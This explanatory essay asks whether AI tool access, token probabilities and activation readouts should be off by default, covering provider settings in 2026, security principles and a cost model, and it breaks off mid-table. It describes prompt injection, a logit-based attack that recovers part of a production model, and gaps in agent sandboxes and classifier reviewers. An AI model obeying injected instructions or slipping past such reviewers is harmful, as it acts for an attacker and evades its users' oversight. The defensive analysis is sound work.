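# Should AI tool access, token probabilities and internal-state readouts be off by default?

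## What the three interfaces expose and what a default is

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini mostly run on machines that their makers own or rent. A customer sends text over an API (application programming interface, a channel for one program to send requests to another) and receives text in return. The company can also let the model use tools to run commands, search the web or act in other software. It can return the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote, and to some of the words it might have written instead. It could also let outsiders read the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer, though ordinary customers rarely get this.

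A default is the setting an interface uses when nobody has chosen one. The three interfaces can have different defaults because their failures hurt different people. A model that runs commands can delete its user's files or attack a stranger's server. Token probabilities worry providers because a customer may be able to use them to work out details of the model's design. Internal-state readouts raise the same worry more strongly, but they are also what some auditors would most like to see, since they may show signs of a lie that can't be detected from the text.

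### From prompt to action

A user might ask a coding assistant to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that describes the project. Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every position in the text. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Training determines what they represent, and a person can learn almost nothing from looking at the raw list.

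The end of the path has a compact formula, which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p)).

Here p is the prompt and g(p) is the last hidden state, a list of h numbers. W is a matrix with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by g(p) gives l logits, the raw scores for every token that could come next. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of logits (4,096 to 8,192 numbers against 32,000 in the LLaMA models the paper cites). This difference lets an attacker learn about the final layer from the scores.

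Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₗ)).

Suppose the vocabulary held three tokens only, and the text so far were "She fed the".

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| fish | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2.41 |

The third column adds up to 11.11, and each probability is that column's entry divided by the sum. The logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability. It also equals the logit minus the logarithm of 11.11, which is 2.41. So the gaps between logprobs are the same as the gaps between logits, and somebody who has all the logprobs knows all the logits up to one shared constant. (Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same probabilities.)

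A top-K API returns logprobs for only the K most likely tokens, so with K = 2 the caller above would see "cat" and "dog". OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, lists a maximum of 20 tokens per position. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, and in 2024 they knew of no production model whose API returned logprobs for the whole vocabulary.

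The server then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so "cat" comes up two times in three. It adds the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. A caller who sees only text can estimate the probabilities by repeating the request, but this is slow. Estimating the 0.09 for "fish" with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 820 draws, while a logprob gives it in one request. This is why evaluators ask for logprobs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they allow a direct estimate of how a model performs, where text alone would require repeated sampling.

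So far the model has only produced text. If tools are on, that text may contain a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the README case, the model writes the name of a tool, here a shell that runs commands, and the command that prints the file. The agent software on the user's machine runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and one turn of the conversation could contain hundreds of calls.

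The tool interface therefore sits at the end of the path, where the model's output becomes action. Switching it off removes that step and leaves the layers, logits and sampling unchanged. It also removes a source of input, since the model reads whatever a tool fetches. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and that nothing in current models enforces the boundaries between them. This makes prompt injection possible. Someone hides instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

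Two controls can limit a tool that is on. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the tool can reach. An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the tool carries it out. OpenAI lets Codex users set the two separately. Under the approval policy "on-request", Codex works inside the sandbox and requests approval when it needs to go beyond it, while "never" turns approval prompts off. The sandbox mode "danger-full-access" removes the limits on files and network. A user who combines that mode with "never" gives the model raw tool access, which is the ability to run commands, reach the network or act in other software without a check on each action.

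A sandbox may also cover less than its owner thinks. The sandbox Bolin describes applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user adds through MCP, a common standard for connecting outside services to a model, must enforce their own limits.

### Reading a model and changing it

Researchers usually classify outside access by how much of this path it exposes. Black-box access exposes only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as logprobs, and white-box access exposes all of them, including activations and gradients (numbers that measure how a small change to each part of the computation would change the result). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides access into finer levels that follow the path backwards, from the output to logits or logprobs, then the last hidden layer, then each earlier layer in turn. Each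 level includes all the ones before it. Even at the first level, text alone is enough for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

An internal-state readout is an interface that returns activations, or measurements computed from them. Raw activations are thousands of numbers per token per layer, while a measurement can be a single number. That number is typically the output of a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a reply is a lie, from another model's outputs or activations. Goyal and colleagues built lie-detection probes with between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, while the models they studied had 24 to 72 billion. A provider could run such a probe on its own servers and give the customer the score without releasing any activations.

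Everything described so far only reads from the model. Permission to change what the model does is separate, though the term "model access" often covers both. Logprobs let a caller read token probabilities, while logit bias lets a caller change them by raising or lowering chosen tokens' scores before softmax. Adding 2 to the logit of "fish" in the example changes the probabilities to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes amount to banning a token or forcing it. A provider can offer logprobs without logit bias, or the reverse. The same distinction applies inside the model, where reading an activation doesn't affect the answer but overwriting it may change what the model says next. Some customers are even allowed to change parameters they can't see. Charnock and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Azure cloud let users fine-tune GPT-4o, that is, continue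 its training on their own data, though its parameters were never public.

Their table of access methods makes roughly this distinction, listing observation of activations under grey-box access and full access to activations, including the ability to change them, under white-box access. As used here, "readout" means observing internal states without changing them.

Many current models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. This trace is output, though it is often mistaken for a view of the model's internal state. The model produces each token of the trace as described above, with logits, softmax and a draw, and the token then joins the input for the next step. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens and visible tokens against the same output limit, and Charnock and colleagues accordingly put raw traces under black-box access. Unlike activations, which are the computation itself, a trace can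 leave out a step that mattered or give a reason that played no part in the answer. A person or a probe can still misinterpret activations.

A provider may show the trace, summarise it or hide it. In the exchange Bolin prints, the customer's software receives a short summary and an encrypted block that only the server can open. This choice affects only the text the customer sees, and whether to give access to activations is a separate decision.

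### Four settings, and what "off" means

An interface that is on by default works until somebody switches it off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex, when run on a user's own machine, can write files in the active workspace by default. Its network access stays off until the user sets "network_access" to "true" in a configuration file. Network access is therefore off with opt-in, which means that the user or an administrator can switch it on without anyone else's permission.

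Under vetted access, only applicants whom the provider or another body has checked can use the interface. Testing before a model's release works roughly this way. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining setting is withheld, which means ordinary customers cannot get the interface at all. The complete list of logits was withheld in 2024.

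The big step in this series is from opt-in to vetting, because an attacker can opt in as easily as anyone else. Leaving an interface off until someone opts in can protect a user who never changes the setting, for instance from a tool that acts on a stranger's instructions, but it can't protect a provider from a paying customer who asks for token probabilities. Only vetting or withholding might do that.

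"Off by default" can also mean simply that an API parameter is optional. OpenAI's reference page lists "logprobs" as optional, and in the page's sample exchange, the request omits it and the response has an empty logprobs field. Any customer who adds the parameter gets the log probabilities, on models that support it. This default need not reflect a judgment about danger, since a reply with twenty alternatives for every token would be many times longer than the text most callers want.

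After Carlini and colleagues told providers that their APIs leaked part of the model, OpenAI and Google changed those APIs to make the attack harder. For security reasons, they restricted something that customers had been able to request. In practice, data is off by default rather than restricted if sending the parameter is enough to get it. Even a refusal doesn't prove a security motive, because OpenAI warns that support for parameters varies between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, and doesn't explain individual gaps.

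In the same API, the model calls no tools by default if the developer has listed none. If the developer has listed some, the default is "auto", which lets the model respond with a message or call any tool on the list. A developer who lists a function that deletes records has therefore already opted in to the model requesting deletions, and the developer's own software has to add any confirmation before each one.

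### Who can set a default

Zhou and colleagues divide an AI service into five layers, and the three interfaces fall in different ones. The provider runs the bottom three: the model, the servers that compute its answers, and the API. Logprobs belong to the API, so the provider decides what a customer can request. The servers, one layer down, produce the activations. The paper's list of what an outsider can observe through the API includes text, top-K logprobs, response times, and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), but not activations.

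Tools mostly belong to the fourth layer, the application that a developer builds on top of the API. According to Bolin, the agent software determines the tools and their accompanying instructions, and the server controls only the content of the system message, the highest-priority text in the prompt. OpenAI makes both Codex and the model behind it, but another company can build an agent on the same API and turn on network access by default for its users.

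A cloud host or reseller may stand between provider and customer, and this can change which rules apply. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that an organisation can store its policy for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code fetches that policy only when it connects directly to Anthropic's API or through a gateway that the organisation has set up. With another host, it uses any policy stored on the employee's machine, and if the administrator put none there, the organisation's rules don't apply.

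OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes two kinds of settings for administrators. Managed defaults are starting values that the employee can change during a session, and Codex restores them at the next launch. Requirements are limits that the employee can't override. An administrator can use them to forbid full access or the "never" approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company similarly permits its own staff only sandboxed modes, blocks some network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

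These limits can fail without anyone deciding to lift them. OpenAI's Codex runs without an organisation's cloud requirements if it finds no valid stored copy and can't fetch a new one. When several managed policies reach one machine, Anthropic's Claude Code normally applies the highest-ranking one and skips most of the others without warning, although a status command lists the ones it skipped.

The user comes below the administrator and can change only what the others have left open. In Claude Code, users share those choices with their colleagues, because Anthropic also allows settings that are stored with a project's files and apply to the whole team.

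Little of this chain applies when the customer holds the model. Zhou and colleagues describe private deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, where the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its user controls every interface. That user can print the full logits, record or overwrite activations at any layer, connect any tool and change the maker's defaults.

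## What providers switch on, gate or withhold in 2026

Customers who can't download a model get only what its provider's servers return. During 2026, OpenAI and Google stopped returning token probabilities (logprobs) from their newest models. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also loosened control over their coding agents by letting a second model approve actions that a person used to approve.

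The table gives the settings as of autumn 2026, except where its last row shows an earlier date. Vibe is Mistral's coding agent. The last column describes an open-weight model that a customer runs on a rented machine with TGI, Hugging Face's software for serving models. A dash means the setting appears in neither the company documents nor the user reports used for the table.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Mistral | Open-weight model on TGI |
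|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Withheld on GPT-6.2; opt-in on some GPT-6 models with reasoning off | Reportedly never offered | Withheld on Gemini 3 models; reports conflict on 2.5 | – | Opt-in |
| Logit bias | In the API, but not for every model | – | – | – | – |
| Full reasoning trace | Withheld; summary opt-in | Withheld on newer models; summary only | Withheld; summary opt-in | Thinking text opt-in | On, if the model writes one |
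| Activations | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Open to whoever runs the model |
| Agent's file edits | On inside the workspace | On with automatic review (Pro, Max, Team); asks first (Enterprise, API) | – | On inside the working directory | – |
| Agent's shell commands | On inside the sandbox | Same as file edits | – | Asks first, except for some read-only commands | – |
| Agent's network access | Off; asks first | Same as file edits | – | – | – |
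| Date | API: November 2026; Codex: May to September 2026 | September to October 2026 | 2026 | November 2026 | Undated |

### How OpenAI's newest models lost logprobs

The change began with reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini meant deleting logprobs from each request, though their software had relied on them to estimate the model's confidence in an answer. Another contributor replied that no OpenAI reasoning model had returned logprobs since o1-preview. The API returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

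Some later GPT-5 versions allowed logprobs when reasoning was turned off. The reasoning effort parameter sets how much a model reasons before it answers, and the value "none" turns reasoning off. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2, quoted by a contributor to *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, the model supported logprobs only at that value. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as the default, so a customer who had never changed the setting could get logprobs by requesting them.

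In practice this worked unevenly. One contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and got the logprob of the chosen token from all four. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but failed on the others with error 500, a server fault. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These failures were probably bugs, since another contributor pointed out that a deliberate refusal returns error 400 or 403 and a message that mentions logprobs.

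With GPT-5.5 the default changed. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for the AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that GPT-5.5 and later models reason unless the caller switches reasoning off, and that the API rejects logprobs while they do. A request that had worked on GPT-5.2 could thus fail on GPT-5.5 when the caller had changed nothing but the model's name. Setting the effort to "none" made it work again. (The institute's own table of defaults gives "medium" for GPT-5.2, which contradicts OpenAI's guide.)

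Then OpenAI released models that always reason. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 announces GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, and notes that it doesn't support logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* adds that customers can't turn reasoning off on Astra or on GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. They can turn it off on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, so these three still accept requests for logprobs. GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, so customers who upgraded from one to the other lost access to logprobs.

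The next generation has no such exception. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave logprobs out of requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and to replace the effort setting "none" with "low".

OpenAI gives no reason in the changelog or in these guides. Security may be the reason, since the company restricted the same data in 2024 after Carlini and colleagues showed that it leaked part of the model. But along with logprobs, OpenAI dropped temperature, which makes the random draw of each token more or less varied, and top_p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens. Neither returns any data, so a wish to hide token probabilities can't fully explain all three removals. Perhaps OpenAI doesn't want developers to change how its reasoning models draw tokens, and didn't think logprobs worth supporting on their own.

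In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tested the parameters one by one found that gpt-5-chat-latest, a non-reasoning version of GPT-5, accepted logit bias but not logprobs. In 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, listed both parameters as unsupported on reasoning models. Logit bias isn't on the GPT-6.2 guide's list of parameters to remove, so it's unclear whether the newest models support it.

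### Google's reversals and Anthropic's absence

Google has changed access to Gemini's token probabilities (logprobs) more than once. Users of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 in *Get logprobs at output token level* were refused them or, in one case, hit a daily limit after three requests. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models, and presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Access remained inconsistent, and one developer in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that over almost a year they had worked only on Vertex AI, then on Google's standard API, then on both, then not at all.

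In spring 2026, token probabilities (logprobs) stopped being available on the newest Gemini models. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro that had worked until then began to return an error saying the model didn't support logprobs. One contributor hoped that this was a side effect of moving the models from preview to full release.

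If a later answer on Google's forum is right, Google deliberately removed logprobs from its Gemini 3.X models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash through both of Google's APIs, and asked whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a decision and whether the feature would come back. The reply was that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It didn't include a reason or address whether the feature would come back.

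It is less clear whether Gemini 2.5 supports logprobs. A contributor to the spring thread reported that they had just stopped working on 2.5 as well, but J_Kvt later found that they worked perfectly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The spring failure may have been temporary, or it may have affected another 2.5 model, since the first contributor didn't name one. The official reply covers only the 3.X models, not 2.5 or Gemini 4. Developers who move to Google's newer Interactions API may also be unable to request logprobs. A user in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* found that it had no fields for requesting them, although the older API did.

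Anthropic has never provided logprobs, according to an article on model APIs that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished. This may well be true, but the article also claims that OpenAI provides none for GPT-5 models, which the users' tests of GPT-5.1 to 5.4 contradict. The article's case for withholding logprobs is that they speed up distillation by giving the copying model more information per example, but it quotes neither Anthropic nor anyone else giving this reason.

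TGI, by contrast, returns logprobs when a user requests "details", as a contributor explains in *Add scores output from TGI*. It can also return them for prompt tokens, but only if whoever started the server enabled this. It doesn't normally return scores for the whole vocabulary, because its interface wasn't built for so much data.

### Traces, summaries and activations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold their models' full reasoning traces and offer summaries instead, according to O'Reilly. Anthropic used to provide the full text but stopped with its newer models. The reported reasons the article gives for hiding traces are to make distillation harder and to let the model reason without censoring itself, which companies consider useful for safety.

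Even the reasoning summary may be off by default. According to the reference for Google's client library, Google returns the model's thoughts only if the caller sets "include_thoughts" and the thoughts are available. OpenAI's callers request a summary with a separate parameter, and UK AISI notes that some accounts must first verify their organisation. Mistral's models reason only if the caller sets the effort to "high", and then return a block of thinking text before the answer.

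With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also restricted how customers can reuse reasoning they can't read. A customer can send the encrypted reasoning from one answer back with the next request so that the model can build on it. The API now drops this reasoning if the customer edits an earlier part of the conversation, switches models in certain ways, or changes the end user or organisation. OpenAI warns that this may make answers worse and that the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work.

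The table lists activations as "withheld" for the four companies because Zhou and colleagues' list of API outputs omits them, and OpenAI's guides to GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 mention no parameter for requesting them. This is weaker evidence than the error messages for logprobs, which are explicit refusals, but customers can't turn on access to activations if no parameter exists for it.

### What coding agents may do when a session starts

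In March 2026 Claude Code still asked the user before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this a safe default and introduced an alternative, auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. This model, the classifier, is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

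Five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Its main reason was that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which it took as a sign that many were clicking without reading. It also cited its own tests, in which the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did.

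Anthropic left auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers and for those who use the API or another company's cloud, to give administrators time to review the change. In August it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. On 22 October it still said it would email Enterprise administrators before the switch.

Claude Code's starting mode depends on the circumstances. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a terminal session on a Pro plan normally starts in auto mode, while a script run under the same plan starts in Manual, where Claude Code must ask before doing anything except reading files. Sessions also start in Manual when Claude Code couldn't fetch certain settings from Anthropic's servers. (Manual is still named "default" in the configuration file because it used to be the default.) Files stored with a project can't switch on auto mode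 or the mode that skips permission checks, but they can select a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. In a terminal, that choice overrides the user's own settings file, so a stranger's repository could loosen the starting mode of someone who had chosen Manual.

Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, whereas Codex starts with its sandbox on and its network access off. Codex can edit files and run commands inside the workspace without asking. By default, its web search uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which OpenAI says reduces exposure to prompt injection. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders that aren't under version control, since there may be no earlier copy of a file to restore. The cloud version can use the network while it installs software, but it goes offline and removes passwords and other secrets before the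 model starts work.

Codex asks the user when it needs to go beyond these limits. In April 2026 OpenAI released an alternative, auto-review, which sends the request to a second agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users could previously choose only between frequent prompts and full access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and network limits stay the same. The reviewer sees the conversation and the proposed action but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It reviews only requests to go beyond the limits, so a command that deletes files within the workspace may run without review.

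OpenAI has kept auto-review opt-in. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app first have to enable it in the settings. This only adds it to a menu and doesn't select it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page. Full access works the same way. However, OpenAI turns auto-review on for its own staff.

Vibe's default mode restricts where a command can reach less than Codex's does, but is stricter about whether the command runs. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* says that Vibe edits files in the working directory without asking, but asks before running most shell commands. A few read-only commands, such as listing a folder, run automatically. Vibe also asks before going outside the working directory and before opening .env files, which often hold passwords. For shell commands, it checks only the paths written in the command itself, so a script could reach a path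 it builds while running.

Mistral is also introducing an opt-in reviewing model, called smart approve. Mistral describes it as "a classifier, not a sandbox", meaning that a command it classifies as safe runs with all the access of the user's account. When Vibe is running from a script and nobody is present to answer a prompt, it refuses every action that would have needed approval.

### Opt-in tools and withheld readouts

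OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Mistral's Vibe all come with their tools on, though with different limits. Users of all three can remove all approval prompts without the provider's permission, although an employer's administrator can forbid it. Claude Code has gone furthest, because Pro subscribers who want to approve each action must now choose Manual mode. Codex users can also opt to disable web search, and Vibe users can opt to refuse all access outside the working directory or have the agent ask before running any tool.

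Access to readouts of the model, by contrast, has narrowed. GPT-6.2 customers can't get logprobs by changing a setting, and it seems Gemini 3 customers can't either. The documentation doesn't offer them to vetted customers. OpenAI vets customers mainly for access to whole models. Organisations need its approval to use GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, and the changelog also lists cybersecurity models for approved defenders. The entries for these models don't mention logprobs or activations. Among the readouts in the table, only OpenAI's reasoning summaries require a check on the customer, and only for some accounts.

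The companies have also explained automatic review more fully than the removal of logprobs. When Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automatic review, they published arguments and test results, which outsiders can dispute. When OpenAI and Google removed logprobs, they published a line in a changelog and a forum reply.

For now, customers can get logprobs by choosing some smaller or older models. GPT-6 Luna accepts logprob requests with reasoning off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did when J_Kvt tested it. OpenAI doesn't provide logprobs for answers that the model reasoned about first.

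## The case for off unless the user asks

On a user's own machine, Codex can't reach the network until the user changes a setting. The case for treating other risky interfaces the same way draws on a security principle that E. Glaser suggested in 1965. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles. Under it, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, rather than allowing access unless a rule forbids it. Students still learn the principle in its original wording, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, the slides for a computer security course.

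### Why a refusal is the safer mistake

The designers of a large system will overlook something and get some of the rules wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that if the system refuses access by default, a mistake tends to lock out somebody who should have had it, and that person soon notices. If the system allows access by default, a mistake tends to let in somebody who shouldn't have had it, which can go unnoticed because nobody tests for it in ordinary work.

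When the coding agent Claude Code can't fetch certain settings, it falls back to Manual mode, which at worst annoys the user. Codex, another coding agent, runs without an organisation's requirements if it can't obtain them, and the employee may see no difference.

The principle relies on refusals doing little harm, which isn't always true. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. Locking the exit in both directions would stop more thieves but could kill people in a fire. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be enough as a rule for connected devices, cars and planes. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving a database could do more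 damage by stopping than by finishing.

But a default applies before the work starts, when nobody depends on the interface yet. The objection is therefore stronger against mid-task refusals and against providers that change a default for existing customers.

### What governments recommend

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, apply the principle to AI. CISA (2023) announced that 23 cybersecurity organisations had co-sealed the guidelines, which list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among their contributors.

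The agencies reason that users typically can't see enough of an AI system, or don't know enough about it, to judge its risks. Providers should therefore take responsibility for their users' security and make the most secure option the default wherever there is a choice. They should explain riskier capabilities and require users to opt in to them. This approach suits tools well, since a user can understand a warning that an agent will be able to delete files.

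The guidelines are less clear about token probabilities and internal-state readouts. They don't mention logprobs, but they do advise providers to give usable outputs "without revealing unnecessary levels of detail to a potential attacker". This advice supports returning less detail, regardless of who turns the interface on. The agencies also prefer that the most secure setting be the only one where possible. Applied strictly, this would mean withholding an interface altogether, so the guidelines support opt-in mainly for capabilities that a provider has already decided to offer.

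On 1 May 2026, CISA announced guidance on AI agents together with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It says an agent should have the fewest privileges its task requires, use only tools from an approved list, and stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. The agent's access can then grow in stages as the organisation learns how it behaves.

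The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as sending data out over the network or deleting critical records. Codex's default seems to meet this requirement for network access. Claude Code's auto mode seems not to meet it, because a classifier can approve such an action in the user's place. The agencies do recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, but as one of several safeguards.

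This advice is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. Somebody using an agent to tidy holiday photos may reasonably accept more risk. The agencies tell operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and to use interpretability tools, which help people understand how a model reached a decision. Customers can't run these tools on activations that the provider withholds, so the 2026 guidance is more consistent with opt-in readouts than with no access to them.

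Cloud companies give similar advice about tools. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, agents have blanket access to the available tools and decide for themselves what they may do. At the fourth, a gateway outside the model checks every tool call and blocks any call that a policy doesn't allow. AWS sells such a gateway, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but its reason is sound. If only the model's own reasoning enforces a limit, someone who misleads the model can get past it.

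### Who gains from an open default

The practical argument is that most customers never need a given interface, and most leave its setting unchanged. Having it on by default therefore exposes many people to a risk that brings them no benefit.

The case for keeping an interface off by default depends on how many customers need it. Most people who install a coding agent want it to edit files, so the case for turning file editing off is weak. The case is stronger for live network access during a session, or for tools that reach email and payments, because many tasks don't require them.

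The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give an invented example of harm from unneeded permissions. An organisation uses an agent to handle purchase approvals and, for convenience, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions appear under the agent's name. The same attack would have achieved much less if the agent's access had been narrower.

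The claim that people leave settings alone needs evidence. Ordinary software provides some, although neither of the following cases is a controlled experiment.

Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Fortune (2021) reported that Google had been encouraging users to turn it on for the past few years. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* announced that the company would automatically enrol a further 150 million users by the end of 2021. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had passed this number and that account compromises among those users had fallen by 50%.

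After years of encouragement, at least 150 million people still hadn't changed the setting. Because Google's products have billions of users, this shows that very many people leave a default alone, but not that most do. If all the accounts were equally at risk, and two-step verification caused the whole 50% fall in compromises and stopped every takeover of an account that kept it, then at least half of the accounts must have kept it on.

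Those assumptions may not hold. Kim describes a decrease among enrolled users, while SC Media reports that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled accounts. These are different comparisons, and the groups in the second may have differed in other ways. Kim's post doesn't explain how Google made the calculation.

### What attackers did when Microsoft blocked macros

Microsoft's case is closer to AI tools because the feature it switched off runs commands. A macro is a small program stored in an Office document. Criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded recipients to run them. According to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), Office already blocked macros by default, but one click on a button in the document turned them on. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove this button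 for files from the internet. Users now see a "Learn More" button instead, which leads to an article about the risk, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using VBA, the main macro language, fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June (Dataconomy, 2022).

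Over the same period, attackers moved to other files. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports a 175% rise in campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files. Office recognises a download by a tag called the Mark of the Web, and containers helped attackers get around this check. Computer Weekly reports that container campaigns rose from about 70 in October to close to 200 in June. Macro and container campaigns together rose from about 140 to about 220, though some campaigns may be counted twice. The new default clearly moved attacks from one method to another, but there is no sign in these figures that it reduced their number.

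Most of the measured fall came before most users had the new default, since The Stack (2022) lists 12 April 2022 as the start of the preview release and 27 July as the start of the main one. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint said that attackers had "got the message that this is coming". This indirectly supports the claim about settings, because attackers who expected most people to get past the new barrier would have had little reason to change tactics. However, some of them had begun changing tactics in autumn 2021, before Microsoft announced the VBA block, so the block can't explain the whole shift.

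The change did make things harder for attackers. Proofpoint later reported that they were testing one technique after another, and that none worked reliably for all of them. Even Emotet, a criminal network that sent over 25 million messages in 2022, was slow to adapt, according to Proofpoint (2023). But Proofpoint counted messages and campaigns, and we would need to know how many people were infected to tell whether users were safer.

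The change also caused problems for customers who relied on macros. Some complained, and in July 2022 Microsoft briefly reversed the change before restoring it. AI providers that switch off a popular tool should expect similar complaints, and should expect prompt-injection attackers to look for whatever tools remain on.

### A worked example

A provider has to weigh the harm of leaving an interface on for users who don't need it against the trouble of leaving it off for those who do. Let q be the share of users who need the interface, and r the expected loss to each user who doesn't need it when it is on by default. If it is off by default, switching it on takes c in time and effort. A share d of those who need it never switch it on, and each of them loses a benefit b.

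An open default costs (1 − q)r per user on average. With the interface off, the remaining needers each pay c and the deterred ones each lose b, which comes to q[(1 − d)c + db] per user. Off is therefore better when

(1 − q)r > q[(1 − d)c + db].

The risk to people who switch the interface on doesn't appear, because they run it under either default. (The deterred needers do avoid that risk, a small point in favour of off that the formula ignores.)

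Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of users need the interface, that opting in costs $20, and that 10% of those who need it are deterred and lose $300 each. The off default then costs 0.05 × (0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $300), or $2.40 per user. The open default costs 0.95 × r per user. That is about $0.48 if r is $0.50, so the interface should be on, and $9.50 if r is $10, so it should be off. The two defaults cost the same when r is about $2.53.

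Changing one assumption at a time moves this break-even point a long way.

| Invented case | Cost of off, per user | Off is better if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
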